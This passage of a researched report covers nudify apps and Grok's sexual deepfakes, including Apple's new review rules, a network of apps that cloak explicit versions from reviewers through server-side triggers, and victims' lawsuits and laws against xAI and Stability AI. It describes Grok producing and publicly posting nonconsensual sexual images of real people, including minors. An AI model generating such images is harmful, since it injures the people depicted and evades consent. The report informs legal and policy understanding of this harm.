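Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company announced stricter rules. Developers must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images, or risk removal from the store. A new rule, 2.5.19, targets apps that hide their real purpose during review and add a feature such as nudification after approval (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Offenders can also lose their developer accounts. Apple had probably started drafting the rules before the group contacted it,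 since three days is a short time, but the group's questions may have affected when it announced them.

Apple acknowledged in its announcement that it had already prohibited nudify apps and hidden features. Tsai (2026) pointed to this in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* and argued that stronger wording would not help because Apple's reviewers cannot defend against apps that change after approval.

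An investigation that Wired published in early November supports him. It described a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, some of them posing as language tutors or workout coaches. Bouchaud, who had earlier analyzed Grok's images, reverse-engineered the apps. When someone installed one, it sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which determined whether the app showed its harmless or explicit version. Ads for the apps linked to their pages in both stores, and downloading an app after clicking one of these ads on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. An Apple reviewer who opened the app normally might therefore see only the harmless version.

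*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). The figure of 400 includes websites, so those 19 may be a larger share of the network's iPhone apps than they seem. But the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. Apple could find more of them only by testing apps after approval, including through the ads that lead people to them.

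## Victims, lawsuits and legislation

Removing an app doesn't help someone whose picture is already circulating. That person can seek redress from the user who requested the picture, the platform that hosts it or the company whose model generated it. US lawmakers have mostly dealt with users and platforms. In 2026, victims and the state of Minnesota also tried to hold AI companies responsible, but no court appears to have decided yet whether the companies can be held responsible.

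Pursuing the user who made the images is often impractical. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made them. Knowing the person's identity may not help much either. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota legislators that a friend of more than 20 years had turned a family photo from her private Facebook account into pornographic images and videos, and had done the same to over 80 other women. Megan Hurley, whom he also targeted, missed two months of work and went into debt.

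xAI has also gone after users. The defendant in its July lawsuit was a South Carolina man who had been arrested for alleged sexual abuse of minors, and the company accused him of "a calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The company also claimed in that suit to have suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is fewer than the 127,000 that Fernández had reported for the year by April. The lawsuit may count only some types of report.

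Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from suing a website over material its users supply, but it does not protect a company from claims over material it helps create. xAI therefore has a strong defense if a court decides that Grok's pictures are the work of the users who request them, but it could be liable if the court decides that the company helped create them.

### Ashley St. Clair

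Ashley St. Clair described deepfakes of herself to NBC News in early January, including one made from a photo taken when she was 14. She sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she said she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, but xAI had failed to take them down. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that she sought damages for emotional distress and other harms, and orders barring xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her.

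St. Clair's claims include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). A design-defect plaintiff typically argues that a product is unreasonably dangerous and that its maker could have chosen a safer design. This approach suits St. Clair because it focuses on what xAI built instead of what any one user typed. It may also help her avoid Section 230, although xAI could reply that the harm came from users' requests.

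There is some evidence that a safer design was possible. When NPR gave several chatbots the prompt "put her in a bikini" in July, Google's and OpenAI's refused, while the free version of Grok returned an error, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. Minnesota's lawyers cite a 2025 decision by a federal judge in Florida allowing a product-liability claim over a chatbot app, but it does not bind judges in New York or Texas.

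xAI's response so far has mostly concerned where the case belongs. On the day St. Clair sued, the company moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and filed its own suit against her in northern Texas. It accused her of breaching its terms of service by suing in New York. She asked the Texas court to throw that suit out, calling it "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026).

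By July she appeared to be losing the dispute over where her case would be heard. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a New York federal judge had refused to pause the transfer of a woman's case to Texas while she petitioned an appeals court. Mealey's summary does not name her, but the defendant, the courts and the allegations match St. Clair's case. No ruling on whether Grok was defective has come to light.

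xAI has used the same tactic against four people who brought a separate proposed class action in San José, California. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, although X's own headquarters is outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called this "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

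The company says three of the four plaintiffs accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. Their lawyers reply that xAI has not shown which screens each of them saw. One man joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding him to later versions. No one alleges that the fourth plaintiff uses X. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. A clause in X's terms seems a weak basis for sending her claims to Texas, and many victims of sexual deepfakes are in the same position.

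### The Tennessee teenagers

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California on 16 March over sexual images made from their school and social media photos. Fortune (2026) reported that they want to represent what they say are thousands of people whom xAI's tools harmed as minors. A judge must approve this before the case becomes a class action. The plaintiffs allege that one perpetrator collected pictures and videos of more than 18 high-school girls and altered some with AI, according to MLex's *xAI sued by Tennessee teens who allege Grok made sexual images* (2026).

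The plaintiffs alleged that the perpetrator used another company's app, which had licensed xAI's model, Quartz reported. He did not use Grok or X directly, according to WPLN. Users of such an app interact only with it, while the licensed model generates the pictures. If the plaintiffs can prove their allegation, they could argue that xAI profited from the app and should have prevented its model from sexualizing children. xAI could answer that it never dealt with the perpetrator and that the app's developer was responsible for its own users.

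On 7 July the plaintiffs' lawyers filed an expanded complaint that added Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator. They wrote that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools." They also proposed two classes. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, one covers people whose childhood photos went through Grok, and the other people whose photos went through apps built on Stability AI's models. The three teenagers now seem to fit the second class better. The plaintiffs may still believe that xAI's model was involved, since an app can use several models, but the link to xAI looks weaker than it did in March.

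Stability AI publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download them and remove restrictions, and the company generally cannot see what people then ask for. The plaintiffs argue that the company still had a choice. They say it restricted sexual content in one version of Stable Diffusion, found that users disliked the change and loosened the restrictions in the next. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had "robust safeguards."

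Two new plaintiffs have a more direct claim against xAI, because both allege that men used Grok itself. One, a woman in Wyoming, says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a photo taken when she was about 11. The other says a classmate's adult relative used a picture from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14.

The Wyoming plaintiff also accuses xAI of hindering the investigation. According to the complaint, the company sent NCMEC only one report about her, which included the original innocent photo but none of the AI-generated images, and ignored repeated requests for the stepfather's IP address. The alleged events date from February or later, and Fernández had assured Senator Grassley that xAI's 2026 reports were more complete, so either this report was an exception or the additions still left out what investigators needed.

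xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment on the expanded suit. Musk had written in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." No ruling on the claims or on class status has come to light.

School cases have also been reported outside Tennessee. Minnesota's lawyers cited reports of boys in several states using nudify apps on photos of classmates, but they gave no national count.

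### The Take It Down Act

The criminal part of the federal Take It Down Act took effect in May 2025, so it already applied when Grok's images spread on X. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made picture that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. When the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. They cannot bring a case over something the adult voluntarily exposed in public, or over a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

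This offense covers publishing and some threats to publish, but not making a picture and keeping it. A person who generates a sexual deepfake of an adult in a private chat does not commit it, and the company that runs the model probably doesn't either. The public replies on X are harder to classify because Grok's account posted them, so prosecutors would have to establish who knowingly published them.

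Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to run a removal process. A victim, or someone acting for them, identifies the picture and states in good faith that the victim did not consent to it. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize platforms that fail to comply, but the Act does not let victims sue them. The requirement took effect four months after St. Clair had asked for removals.

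It is hard to tell how well platforms have applied the rule, because the Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive, how quickly they act or how often they refuse. X took down posts linking to sexual deepfakes in June, but only after Wired asked about them. This suggests such posts could stay up until a journalist noticed, though the people depicted in the deepfakes may never have filed a request.

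Most bikini pictures probably fall outside the Act. It borrows its definition of an intimate picture from an earlier federal law, which requires the picture to show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple; sexual fluids; or sexually explicit conduct. Senator Cruz's claim that Grok's posts were a violation is therefore well supported only for posts more explicit than swimwear pictures.

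One argument for a wider reading rests on the legal definition of sexually explicit conduct, which includes "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. In a 1994 child pornography case, *United States v. Knox*, a federal appeals court held that this does not require nudity. A prosecutor could try to apply that reasoning to a picture of someone in transparent or very small underwear, but it would be a stretch for an ordinary bikini. Platforms can still remove such pictures voluntarily, and the Act protects them from liability for removals made in good faith.

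### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

Minnesota went further by regulating the technology used to make sexual deepfakes. Earlier state laws mostly penalized people who made or shared them, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. However, Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at nudify services.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to nudify an image. Nudifying means adding an "intimate part" not shown in the original, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to the person pictured. The ban exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which probably protects conventional photo editors. The law also bans advertising nudify services, which could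 matter to app stores that sell ads in their search results.

Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. At that maximum, 200 unlawful uses would cost a company $100 million.

This law probably does cover many bikini pictures. Its definition of an intimate part includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so replacing a woman's jeans with a bikini would usually be covered. It also has no exception for consent, so on its face, a service would break the law by letting an adult make such a picture of themselves.

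That breadth is central to xAI's challenge. The company sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. xAI says it could cover harmless pictures of people in swimwear, shirtless men and satire, such as an AI image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The last example is weaker than the others, since few people would believe the bodies were real.

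xAI also objects that a company can be liable without knowing about a picture or intending anyone to make it, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. The US Justice Department filed a statement in August arguing that the law reaches further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

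Minnesota's lawyers answered that xAI had no speech of its own at stake, because it only provides a tool that users make pictures with. They added that xAI could not speak for those users, since it prohibits them from nudifying real people and has sued one for doing so. They also argued that the state was regulating what a tool does, not the ideas in a picture. Courts are more lenient toward such laws than toward laws that single out speech for its content.

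The state has a strong case where the images are child pornography or obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. xAI also accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping nonconsensual fake nudes. The claim that the law ignores content is less convincing, because whether a service breaks it depends on what the resulting picture shows. But to get the whole law struck down, xAI would have to show that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it can legitimately ban.

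Both sides' positions could cause problems in the victims' lawsuits. Minnesota's description of Grok as a tool with which users create images resembles the argument an AI company would make under Section 230. If xAI instead claimed the images as its own speech, victims would find it easier to hold the company responsible for them.

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing. He also wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, calling the issues complex and saying he would consider them when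 he ruled on the state's request to dismiss the case.

Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had by then already changed Grok for users in Minnesota. This suggests that the law had some effect even before the state enforced it, and supports the state's claim that xAI could comply at modest cost.

On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals the ruling. xAI had disputed the finding that it sued too late and said that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether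 the judges doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI.

### The DEFIANCE Act and Congress

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January, while Grok's images were still in the news. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee have sponsored a companion bill in the House, but no record of a House vote has been found.

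A victim could sue someone who knowingly shared or solicited a sexual deepfake, or who made one intending to share it, if that person knew the victim had not consented or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would not have to prove how much money they had lost, which helps when the main injury is humiliation or fear.

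The bill would help victims most against a user who can be identified and has enough money to pay. It would be harder to use against xAI, because a victim would have to show that the company knew about a particular picture or the lack of consent. The bill also uses the federal definition of an intimate picture, so it probably wouldn't cover most bikini edits.

NBC News reported that House Democrats had also written to Musk with questions and asked him to respond by 5 March. No answer appears to have become public. As the minority party, the Democrats could not issue a subpoena on their own if he ignored them. No independent source confirms that Ingram wrote the story about the letter.
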